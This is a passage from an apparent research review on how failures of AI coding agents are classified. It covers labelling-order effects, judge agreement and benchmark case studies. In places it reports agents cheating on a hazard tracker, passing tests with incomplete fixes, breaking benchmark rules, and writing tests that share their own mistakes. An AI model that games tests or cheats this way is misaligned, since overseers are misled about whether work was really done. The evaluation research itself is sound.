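| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix without checking it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Took an unusual but workable approach |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at great length without focus |

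A Lucky Pass can still be a correct solution. An agent may reach a correct patch by brute force, and the "divergent but valid" group consists of valid solutions by definition. Only the 41 incomplete implementations, 3.6% of all passes, match the definition of a false pass. Even these are uncertain, because the method assigns the types from automatic measurements of the trajectory, such as how much of the known editing work the agent covered. An agent that found a shorter complete fix could score low on that measure.

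The proportion of Lucky Passes varied widely between models:

| Model | Pass rate on the 47 tasks | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |

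These figures probably reflect differences in style as well as quality. Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of the quick, unverified fixes. Skipping the check is risky in general but may be harmless on a simple bug. The comparison could also favour models that often succeed, because they can supply more of the trajectories that define a good route. On one task the researchers examined closely, the choice of trajectories for the map explained 64% of the variation in the scores.

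Sahoo and colleagues validated parts of the method. Five engineers and two language models agreed closely on the purpose of individual actions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), and the fixed rules matched their consensus 94% of the time. This supports the labels for single steps, but not the judgement that a whole trajectory succeeded by luck. A closely related score, which combines the comparisons of route and order, ranked a random passing trajectory above a random failing one about 77% of the time. How an agent works is therefore related to whether it passes, but many trajectories that look sound fail and many untidy ones succeed.

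Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63% of the Lucky Passes. Weak tests in those tasks could be one reason, though a task that is hard to explore could also produce many untidy passes. Someone would have to read the patches to find out.

Some agents pass by cheating. Across the 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Other models' rates on the tracker include 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to East Money's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

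An analysis that covers only failures misses every faulty solution that passes the tests, even when the pass rate is correct. Suppose that a benchmark's tests reject ten correct solutions and accept ten faulty ones. The two errors cancel out in the pass rate, but the failure profile includes ten solutions that have no mistake and leaves out ten that do. To find the missing ones, researchers would also have to read a random sample of passing solutions. If 5% of passes were false, a sample of 100 would contain about five, enough to reveal the problem but too few to show which kinds of mistake the tests usually miss.

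## How far the labels depend on the labelling procedure

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared the kinds of mistake that twelve models make and found that the result depended largely on the labelling procedure. The tasks were mathematical word problems, but several studies of code use a similar procedure, in which a model judge reads each failed attempt and a fixed rule turns its findings into a single category.

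The problems came from a public benchmark and covered eleven languages. Accuracy ranged from 0.5% for Neural-Chat-7b, a small open model, to 70.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the twelve models. It looked for evidence of three kinds of mistake:

- **Collapse:** the model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- **Drift:** the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that carries through to the answer.
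- **Format instability:** the answer breaks a required format.

A fourth category took the failures that showed none of these.

### One failure, two categories

Suppose a model is asked to calculate a worker's pay for a ten-hour shift, at $10 an hour for the first eight hours and $15 an hour after that. Its working includes the rate change and correctly gives $80 for the first eight hours, but it then uses $10 an hour for the last two as well, so the answer is $100 instead of $110. This error is collapse, because the higher rate appears in the working and is then dropped. It is also drift, because the early steps are right and a later one is wrong. Beesetty's classifier tested for collapse first and stopped at the first match, so it would have recorded only collapse.

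Half of the 1,546 failures fitted more than one category in this way, and nearly all of these fitted both collapse and drift. The first two figures in the table are the shares each category kept when the classifier tested for it last.

| Evidence found by the judge | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
| Drift only | 14.9% |
| More than one category | 50.1% |
| None | 8.5% |

If the classifier tests for collapse first, failures that fit both collapse and another category are all labelled collapse, and its share rises from 26.4% to 76.4%. Drift's share ranges from 14.9% to 64.7% for the same reason. Collapse was the most common category in three of the six possible test orders, and drift was the most common in the other three. With the original order, collapse was the most common category for every model. When Beesetty tested for drift before collapse, drift was the most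 common for eleven of the twelve models.

The order in which categories are tested can also reverse a comparison between models. Collapse accounted for 90.2% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's when it was tested first. Those shares fall to about 18% and 52% when drift is tested first. Neural-Chat-7b's share changes far more because 72.3% of its failures fitted several categories, compared with 10.9% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 was judging its own work, and Beesetty could not tell whether its failures were actually easier to classify.

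### The category, the judge or the prompt

Beesetty next asked native speakers, one for each language, to read 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa = 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also said whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. On this question, their agreement with the judge was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.093).

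The category might be too vague for anyone to apply, the judge might be unable to apply it, or the judge's prompt might be at fault. To distinguish between these explanations, Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to label the same 142 failures, then gave Sonnet 5 the human reviewers' instructions.

| Raters compared | Failures | Kappa for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First human and original judge | 142 | 0.093 |
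| First human and second human | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second human and original judge | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second human and judge with human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| The judge with each set of instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

The two humans agreed fairly well, so people can apply the category consistently. Given the humans' instructions, the same judge agreed with the second human almost as closely as the first human did, which means most of the original disagreement came from the prompt.

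The original prompt and the human instructions differed in four ways. The prompt instructed the judge to count details the model had invented as well as those it had noticed, to search every transcript for every kind of mistake, and to compare the work with the reference answer. The human instructions contained one yes-or-no question and an example. Beesetty did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

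The human result has limits too. Both reviewers saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category. The comparison also leaves out 21 failures that the second reviewer marked "unclear". Counting all of those as collapse would lower the agreement between the reviewers to 0.467.

A second model would have been a poor substitute for the second human. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the original prompt, and its kappa was 0.333 with the original judge but at most 0.09 with either human. Two models can agree because their instructions lead them to the same misreading.

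### The missing clause

In the human sample, the original judge labelled 66.2% of the wrong answers as collapse, while the first reviewers labelled 36.6% that way. The gap was especially wide in Bengali, at 83.9% against 12.9%. Anyone who saw only the judge's labels would have concluded that models often lose track of details in Bengali.

Beesetty read the Bengali problems and found that one was missing the phrase "with spots". In the English text, each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies "with spots", so 801 of the 900 puppies are spotted and the expected answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit the phrase, so only 99 puppies are described as spotted and the answer is 11%. None of the twelve models gave the expected answer to either version of this problem in those two languages.

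The judge recorded collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese attempts in the sample, while the two rounds of human reviewers recorded it in 4 and 8. The models had solved the problem they were given, but its translations contained an error. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed the error because all the numbers were still there.

Without the group of problems that contained this error, the judge labelled failures as collapse at only 1.17 times the human rate, so the translation error explains much of the excess. But kappa rose only to 0.180, so the judge and the humans still disagreed about which failures were collapse.

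### From an observed failure to a remedy

Changing the order of Beesetty's tests changed the categories without changing any of the failures. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, offer a useful distinction here, between observed failures, the categories researchers choose, the weaknesses that cause the failures, and possible remedies. A missing import illustrates all four:

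| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed failure | A program stops because it uses a library that it never loaded |
| Chosen category | "Missing import", or "dependency error" in a broader taxonomy |
| Underlying weakness | Perhaps the model loses track of which libraries its code uses |
| Possible remedy | A tool that adds missing imports |

Researchers can observe a failure and test a remedy, but they have to infer the weakness that caused the failure. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely the error categories match these underlying weaknesses.

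This gap affects their own proposal that failures within a fixed setting fall into a few recurring kinds. They cite a finding, based on data from Wen and colleagues, that two Python exceptions account for 86% of failures on HumanEval. One of the two is AssertionError, which on that benchmark generally means that the code gave a wrong output in a test. Many different mistakes can produce it, and Wen and colleagues traced the errors to 19 causes.

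A remedy can also cover several categories. Arbuzov and colleagues give the example of a Python interpreter, which can prevent errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion. Which of two overlapping categories a failure is assigned to matters little if they have the same remedy, but much more if the remedies differ, as they do for a missing import and a wrong algorithm.

### Which code analyses are exposed

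Labels for compiler stages depend little on the order of the checks, because a program has to compile before it can run. Later checks may have no natural order. If *PDEAgent-Bench* checked speed before accuracy, for example, solvers that fail both checks would count as slow instead of inaccurate.

Root causes assigned by judgement have no natural order. A program can reflect a misreading of the task, use a slow algorithm and mishandle an edge case, and each may be enough to make it fail. Even fixed rules may have this problem if their categories overlap. In the TrajEval study of coding agents, for example, an agent could lose a nearly correct fix and also make repeated edits that make no progress, so the shares of those two categories may depend on which rule the labelling program applies first.

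Some studies base the primary label on the earliest mistake. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) does this for 263 failures and records later problems in checking or repair as secondary labels. Suppose an agent writes working code but never connects it to the program's real interface, then misses the problem because it tests the code directly. The missing connection gets the primary label, and the unsuitable test gets a secondary one. Choosing by order in time is less arbitrary than choosing by the order of a list, but the earliest mistake is not always the easiest to prevent. In this example, a test through the real interface might have exposed the missing connection.

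Raters also have to agree on where the first mistake occurred. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests systems that store experience from earlier coding tasks and supply it to agents. A script assigned each of 231 failures to one of four stages, and two model judges then relabelled them from the same written definitions. Kappa was 0.32 and 0.24 between each judge and the script, and 0.35 between the two judges. The most common disagreement was over whether the system had failed to select the right experience or had supplied it in degraded form. When a judge and the script agreed on how strongly the supplied text matched the original experience, they chose the same stage 78.3% of the time.

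Symptoms are usually easier to label than causes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to a coding agent's work. On a sample of 100, two researchers chose exactly the same labels for what went wrong in 79% of cases, and for why it went wrong in 65%. The model judge, GPT-5.4, matched the agreed labels for what went wrong in 84% of cases, and for why in 72%. When the judge labelled each aspect of an episode in a separate prompt instead of all at once, only 61% of its cause labels stayed the same.

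Clear definitions can make some root causes easier to label. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 mistakes made by model judges into seven root causes and agreed on 29 (kappa = 0.957). The paper attributes this agreement to definitions based on observable behaviour. Thirty cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that annotators will agree more often on a label such as "the agent never ran the tests" than on "the agent misunderstood the task".

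### Several labels or fractions of one

The simplest way to remove the effect of order is to let a failure have several labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents, argues that several explanations of one failure can be valid at once. Applied to Beesetty's data, this approach would report evidence of collapse in 76.4% of failures and of drift in 64.7%, whatever the order of the tests. But the shares would no longer add up to 100%, and they wouldn't show how many failures fixing one of the two problems would prevent.

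LoLBench uses fractional attribution, which divides each failure among its categories so that the total is 100% again. If each failure were split equally, collapse would account for about 51% of Beesetty's failures and drift for about 40%. These shares depend on the chosen weights, and an equal split is a convention that doesn't measure how much each mistake contributed.

Counting labels as whole failures or as fractions does not correct for a judge that misapplies a category. If a prompt leads the judge to apply the collapse label too often, the extra labels will appear in the totals under both methods.

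### Adjudication and calibration

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe SWE-Touch, a benchmark in which a simulated user inserts a plausible but wrong change into the code while an agent is working on it. They examined 526 runs in which an agent failed a task that it had solved without the interference. Two separate calls to GPT-5.5 labelled each run and agreed on the main category in 494 cases (93.9%). A third call decided the other 32.

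The user's wrong code was still active at the end of 63.3% of the runs. The disagreements cover only 6.1% of the runs, so this category would remain the largest however the third call had resolved them. But all three calls used the same model and the same definitions, so their agreement could come from a shared misreading, as with DeepSeek and Beesetty's original judge.

The SWE-Touch prompt requires the judge to assign each run one main category and to give a specific code defect priority over poor testing. A run in which the agent replaced the user's code with another wrong version and never tested it would therefore count as "incorrect replacement". The four code-defect categories account for 94.3% of runs, so poor testing can be the main category in at most 5.7%. The judge records missing tests separately as a secondary observation, so this low share is not evidence that agents usually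 test well.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared their model judge's labels with human labels. They analysed failed attempts by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at difficult tasks from 45 benchmarks, including many outside programming. Two panels of three people labelled 182 attempts, and the kappa between the panels was 0.66. After 14 rounds of changes to the category definitions, the kappa between the judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the combined human labels was 0.51. The researchers tuned and scored the judge on the same 182 attempts, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

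Small changes in the wording of category definitions had large effects. For attempts that ran out of time, a short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. A longer definition, with an instruction to prefer this category over those about the content of the work, gave a kappa of 0.0 because the judge never assigned the category.

Shi and colleagues also tried asking the judge a separate yes-or-no question for each category, which worked less well than having it choose up to three categories from the full list. In Beesetty's experiment, however, a yes-or-no question was part of the prompt that worked far better. No single format seems to be best, so a judge's prompt needs testing against human labels for the categories in question.

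The judge's labels reached a kappa of at least 0.5 with the human labels in six of the twelve categories. Shi and colleagues report those six individually and combine the rest as "Others". This avoids giving shares for categories that the judge can't identify reliably, but it also hides some potentially useful ones, such as claiming success without checking.

An overall agreement figure can conceal differences between categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studied reasoning by compressed models, found 71.3% agreement between two judge passes on 600 outputs. Agreement was 90.3% for outputs without a failure but 0% for a category in which one early error spreads unnoticed.

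### Four checks before comparing models

Beesetty recommends four checks:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the leading category changes, report how many failures show evidence of each category instead.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. Beesetty's first results, from six languages on which the models did relatively well, showed almost the same rate of collapse for the judge (62.1%) and the reviewers (58.6%). The large gap appeared only when the other languages came in.
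4. If the judge uses a category much more often than people do, read the tasks responsible before blaming the judge or the models.

The first two checks require almost no extra work because they use existing labels, but only the last two can reveal a poor prompt or a faulty task. Even when people reproduce a label, it may be wrong about the cause of the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording a failure as unresolved when the evidence fits several causes.

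Researchers can also choose the judge and prompt before they see the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined the use of language models to label text for research. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. That figure comes from a deliberate search for false findings, but someone who tries several prompts and keeps the most interesting result could make the same error by accident.

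### When the totals can still be right

Unreliable labels for individual failures can still yield stable totals. If a judge wrongly adds ten failures to a category and wrongly leaves out ten others, the category's share stays correct. Tang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat their whole analysis on 500 sessions. It found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and a similar distribution of symptoms. But when the two models labelled the same episodes, they agreed on the cause only 60% of the time.

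A comparison can rank models correctly even if the errors don't cancel, provided that the judge makes each kind of error equally often for every model. If a category's true share is 10% for model A and 30% for model B, the judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, will report 36% and 48%. Both figures are too high and the gap is too small, but the order is right. The correction described by Lee and colleagues would recover the true shares.

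The models' order can change if the judge makes more errors on one model's work. Suppose model A's transcripts are harder to follow, so the judge wrongly adds 50% of the failures outside the category instead of 30%. Model A's reported share then rises to 54%, above model B's 48%, although its true share is still a third of model B's. Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected judge verdicts could also distort rankings in real data from chatbot comparisons based on human votes.

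In Beesetty's results, the share of failures that fitted several categories ranged from 10.9% to 72.3% across models, which is a reason to doubt that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. The human sample was too small to test whether the models' ranking would change. To test this, people would have to label enough failures from each model to measure the judge's error rates separately. Even if the totals were stable, that would not make the individual labels reliable enough to decide which repair a particular program needs.

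## What the failure profiles agree on and where they differ

The seven cases so far differ in what they label and how. One counts faulty functions and another counts whole sessions of an agent's work, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Case | Unit labelled | Who or what labels | Reliability check | Main finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval functions (2024) | Incorrect solution (557) | Researchers | Kappa of 0.91 between two of them | Most models mainly misread the task or left out steps | Only 18 solutions from the best model |
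| *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) | Failed class (500) | Three annotators | Fleiss' kappa above 0.7 | Logic errors lead, followed by broken links between parts | Each strategy's sample comes from one model |
| *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) | Program that crashes or does not compile (86,726) | GPT-4.1-mini | Matched experts' labels on 81–91% of a sample | Missing imports and type mismatches lead the compilation errors | No wrong outputs or timeouts |
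| Three engineering benchmarks (2026) | Attempt | Grading software | None for stages; kappa of 0.78 for causes of wrong controller behaviour | Many programs run but give wrong or slow results | An early failure hides later ones |
| Contest programs (2025–2026) | Failed program | Contest medallists | A separate study reran problems with a correct plan | o3-mini's errors are mostly in the algorithm | A correct algorithm may still lead to faulty code |
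| TrajEval on SWE-bench Verified (2026) | Failed trajectory | Fixed rules | A researcher matched 77 of 100 detailed labels | Stronger models usually edit the right functions and still fail | One reference patch defines the right place |
| OpenAI's audits (2026) | Benchmark task | Engineers, with AI agents in the second audit | Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro found 27% and 34% of tasks broken | Flawed tasks may cause many failures | Reviewers skipped tasks that nothing had flagged |

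### Whether stronger models fail later

In *PDEAgent-Bench*, TrajEval and the harness study, stronger models tended to get further before they failed.

In *Beyond Pass Rate* (June 2026), nine open models attempted 2,707 LeetCode problems in up to 12 programming languages. Compilation errors were the most common failure for every model and made up 63% of all failures. This looks like a counterexample, but the models date from 2024 and have only 3 to 27 billion parameters, so even the best of them, Yi-Coder-9B, with an average score of 23.6%, is weak next to the models in most of the other cases. The better models among the nine also tended to fail at a later stage.

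*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou et al., 2026) tests much stronger models on a harder task, building complete business applications such as a help desk or an online shop. The agent receives a requirements document of about 4,400 lines and has to set up the database, server and user interface and get them all running. The best result was 20.7%, by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

Ren and colleagues sorted 480 units of work by how far the agent got. Each unit is probably one run, since 30 tasks, eight models and two harnesses give 480 combinations.

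| How far the agent got | Share of the 480 units |
|---|---|
| The application never ran, or was unstable | 63.5% |
| It responded, but lacked foundations such as a working login | 32.1% |
| It worked, but its business logic was shallow | 3.8% |
| It worked apart from one main weakness | 0.6% |

The paper does not state who assigned these categories, and it reports no check on them. It concludes that the main obstacle is configuring and connecting the parts of the system, not writing the logic. The figures are weak evidence that logic is the lesser obstacle, because nobody can test the logic of an application that never starts. A better test would give the agents a working setup and have them write only the logic. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, a ready-made program skeleton helped very little.

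Stronger models got further in SaaSBench, however. In Claude Code, the lowest-scoring model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, earned 13.1% of the points for deployment (getting the application running) and 0.7% for business logic, while Opus 4.7 earned 22.8% and 8.8%. Deployment was usually the highest-scoring of the six areas. This is consistent with setup being the main obstacle, because most other checks score zero without a running application, so deployment will normally score highest even when most attempts fail there.

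The stage at which code fails seems to depend on both the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on both PDEAgent-Bench and SaaSBench. On PDEAgent-Bench, where they had to write a single equation solver, their code often ran but missed a limit. On SaaSBench, where they had to assemble an application, none scored more than 23% of the deployment points, even though this time they could run and debug their work. Because the models were the same, the difference must come mainly from the tasks.

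A model tends to fail late on tasks it can almost solve and early on tasks far beyond its ability. If researchers replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a much harder one, the share of early failures may therefore rise even though the models have improved.

### How much belongs to the language or the prompt

Models can fail the same task in quite different ways when the programming language changes. For *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated the 164 HumanEval tasks and 84 class-writing tasks into Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. Little Cangjie code is public, so models have seen few examples in training. They tested DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE-4.5, Kimi-K2-0905, Qwen3-235B-2507, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GPT-5.

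Claude Sonnet 4 failed only two HumanEval tasks in Python in 2025, while GPT-5 passed just 6.7% of the HumanEval tasks in Cangjie when given only the task description. Across the six models and both sets of tasks, 83.9% of the failed Cangjie programs contained syntax from another language, such as a Python-style loop, which the compiler rejected.

Cheng and colleagues then added a short grammar summary to the prompt. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and leave out a few crashes and timeouts.

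| First problem found | Description only | With grammar summary |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax from another language | 1,186 (83.9%) | 283 (30.0%) |
| Missing or misused library function | 175 (12.4%) | 327 (34.6%) |
| Wrong type, or a change to a fixed value | 37 (2.6%) | 154 (16.3%) |
| Duplicate definition, often a clash with the test program | 0 | 84 (8.9%) |
| Wrong output | 8 (0.6%) | 87 (9.2%) |
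| All failures, out of 1,488 attempts | 1,414 | 944 |

The summary removed about 900 syntax failures, but only 470 more programs passed. Most of the others now failed for a different reason. Library errors nearly doubled and wrong outputs rose about tenfold, presumably because syntax errors had been masking them.

The grammar summary often mattered more than the choice of model. It raised each model's pass rate by 23 to 46 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by 13 points without it and 26 points with it. It also changed which model ranked first. Kimi-K2 led without the summary (15.3%, against 4.8% for GPT-5), but GPT-5 led with it (50.4%, against 40.7% for Kimi-K2).

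Extra information can also lower a model's pass rate. When GPT-5 received a correct Python solution to translate in addition to the grammar summary, its pass rate on the HumanEval tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, and the share of its programs that compiled fell from 67.1% to 45.1%. The Python solution seems to have made the model revert to writing Python.

The labels in this study are unusually consistent. Two model judges from different companies chose the same category for about 99% of failures (kappa of 0.98 or more), and they matched nearly all of the 788 labels a researcher assigned by hand. The compiler's message usually makes the category clear.

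The programming language affects results even when it is a common one. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 77% of the problems in at least one language, but its average score across all languages was 22%. Many of its failures were therefore on problems for which it had found a working algorithm in another language. Some of this gap is due to luck, because a model that tries a problem up to 12 times has more chances to find the algorithm.

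The prompt can change the failure profile within a single language. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (June 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems in Python, using two prompts. One asked for code only, and the other for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof before the code.

| | Code only | Plan and proof first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: problems solved | 145 | 116 |
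| Claude Sonnet 4.6: problems solved | 196 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: compilation errors | 9 of 119 failures | 31 of 115 failures |

With the longer prompt, 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures were wrong answers and only 6 were compilation errors. Claude, the stronger model, had the larger share of early failures, which goes against the usual pattern.

The researchers attribute Claude's extra compilation errors to formatting. Claude often wrote more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before starting its code, and then failed to mark the code off properly. But replies were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which cut some of them short, and a program that breaks off halfway through a line is invalid Python. The published counts do not separate the two causes, and neither is evidence that Claude knows less Python than GPT-4o.

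These errors may also have hidden a benefit of planning. Of Claude's 284 programs without a compilation error, 70% passed. If the 22 additional programs that failed to compile had passed at the same rate, Claude would have solved about 215 problems instead of 200. This estimate is probably too high, since harder problems tend to need longer proofs and so run into the limit more often.

The researchers expect formatting tools and compiler feedback to help only marginally. That is reasonable for GPT-4o, but compilation errors were 27% of Claude's failures, and a higher token limit or a second attempt might have fixed many of them. The two models had only one timeout between them, but this is not very informative because the grader ran at most three small public tests per problem.

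### Whether profiles tell models apart

In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared failure profiles on a larger scale than most studies of coding agents. Their benchmark's 2,000 tasks span ten programming languages and include new features, bug fixes, tests and deployment. They took 600 failed trajectories each from Claude Sonnet 4 (the May 2025 version), Qwen3-Coder-480B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all running in SWE-Agent, and had a model sort them into six categories.

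The profiles were broadly alike. Misread requirements made up 30–34% of each model's failures, and incomplete or harmful fixes made up 29–42%. Gaps in technical knowledge accounted for only 5–8%.

Some differences are too large to be chance. Incomplete or harmful fixes made up 42% of Qwen3-Coder's failures and 32.7% of Claude's, a gap of about nine percentage points with a margin of error of about five. The four-point range in misread requirements, however, could easily be chance.

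Differences in the labels may come from the judge rather than the models, though. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models under study, and the profiles could differ just because it labels its own output more leniently or interprets it more easily. Xu and colleagues cite 87% agreement between model judges and human experts to support the method, but that figure comes from an earlier study by other researchers. They report no comparison with human labels for their own six categories.

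The two largest categories also overlap. "Requirement misinterpretation" includes failing to identify the root cause, and "incomplete solution" includes fixing a symptom instead of the root cause. A patch that hides an error message without correcting the bug fits both, so the number of failures in each depends on how the judge classifies such patches.

The models did not fail the same tasks, either. In SWE-Agent, Gemini did better than Qwen3-Coder on questions about understanding code (51.8% against 42.1%) and worse on bug fixes (13.1% against 20.3%). Bug fixes therefore likely make up a larger share of Gemini's failures, which could make the two profiles differ even if both models made the same kinds of mistake on each type of task. Comparing only the tasks that all three models failed would remove this problem.

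Failure profiles seem to distinguish models best when one model has a specific habit that anyone can see in the record. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop in 8.3% of its failures, which is fairly easy to recognise from the repeated commands in the log. In the earlier cases, CodeScout-14B often stopped its search partway through, and nearly all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's C++ compilation errors were missing imports. Each of these habits also suggests a remedy. Broad categories such as "incomplete solution" distinguish models less clearly and give developers little to act on. Some models also have no distinctive habit. Extra training on code, for example, cut Qwen2.5's errors sharply but left its profile almost unchanged.

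Even a clear pattern in a model's failures may be partly due to its harness. The analysis of the 1,800 trajectories covers only SWE-Agent. Qwen3-Coder scored 27.2% in SWE-Agent and 21.9% in Claude Code, and in the TrajEval study its failure profile differed considerably between harnesses.

### What is known about current models

Scores for current models are easier to find than failure profiles. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into an index of software-engineering ability. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, gives index scores of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra. The index is useful for ranking the models, but it does not include how either one fails.

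*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 105 tasks involving websites, games, mobile apps and DevOps (the systems that run and monitor software). In one condition, each model could read, edit and run code. In the other, it could also see screenshots of the running application and operate it with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra solved 59.9% of tasks with this extra access, averaged over the four areas, and about 11% without it. Claude Fable 5 solved about 40% with the extra access.

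The two conditions are in effect an experiment on why the agent fails. In 63 of the tasks, the agent needs information from materials such as drawings or the application's display. The table shows the average pass rates of the eight models tested in all four areas.

| Tasks | Code only | With screenshots and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web, materials needed (14) | 8.9% | 50.9% |
| Games, materials needed (9) | 2.8% | 26.4% |
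| DevOps, materials needed (20) | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Mobile, materials needed (20) | 0.6% | 39.4% |
| Web, code and instructions sufficient (22) | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Games, code and instructions sufficient (20) | 10.6% | 10.0% |

On average, screenshots helped only where they supplied missing information. Many of the code-only failures were therefore due to what the agent could not see, and a labeller with only the final code might have mistaken them for misread requirements. Astra is a partial exception, because its pass rate still doubled, from 27.3% to 54.5%, on the 22 web tasks that did not need screenshots. It may have made better use of the chance to test its own changes.

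Some of the other runs failed even though their code was correct, because a run must also follow the benchmark's rules on using tools and observing the application. With screenshots available, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct patches for 18 of the 36 web tasks but scored zero because all 18 runs broke those rules. Claude Fable 5 had three correct patches that didn't count for the same reason, and Astra had none. A failure profile for these models would need a separate category for runs that produce a correct patch but break the rules.

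Wang and colleagues also describe individual failures. In one web task, resizing an object exposed a second bug that made the object impossible to select. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed the resizing but not the second bug. Astra dragged the object after its first fix, noticed the problem and corrected it. In a scheduling task, Astra copied two connections and one delay incorrectly from the plan. It then wrote tests containing the same mistakes, so its program passed those tests but failed the benchmark's.

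In these examples, the agent reached the right code and got part of the behaviour right, which fits the idea that strong models fail late. But they are illustrations, and there are too few of them to show how common each kind of failure is. If someone read two failures for each model, area and condition, a category's share could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If both failures were of the same kind, the 95% confidence interval for that category's true share would run from about 16% to 100%. A category that caused 30% of all failures would be absent from both about half the time.

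Combining the pairs would not solve the problem, because the areas have different numbers of failures. With screenshots, Astra failed 4 DevOps tasks and 18 game tasks. Two from each would cover half of its DevOps failures but only a ninth of its game failures, so the combined sample would greatly overrepresent DevOps. Astra failed only 43 tasks in total in this condition, so it would be better to label them all. At the HumanEval study's pace, that would take one person about 25 hours, although an agent's trajectory probably takes longer to read than a short function.

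The newest evidence, in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), is about work more generally. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

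The 17-point gap does not show that Fable 5.2 writes better code. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design, planning research projects and analysing a data centre. A model might write code while doing any of these, but the graders judged the finished work. Relying on a first attempt could hurt a coding agent too, and checking the trajectories for changes that the agent never tested would help show how often it does.
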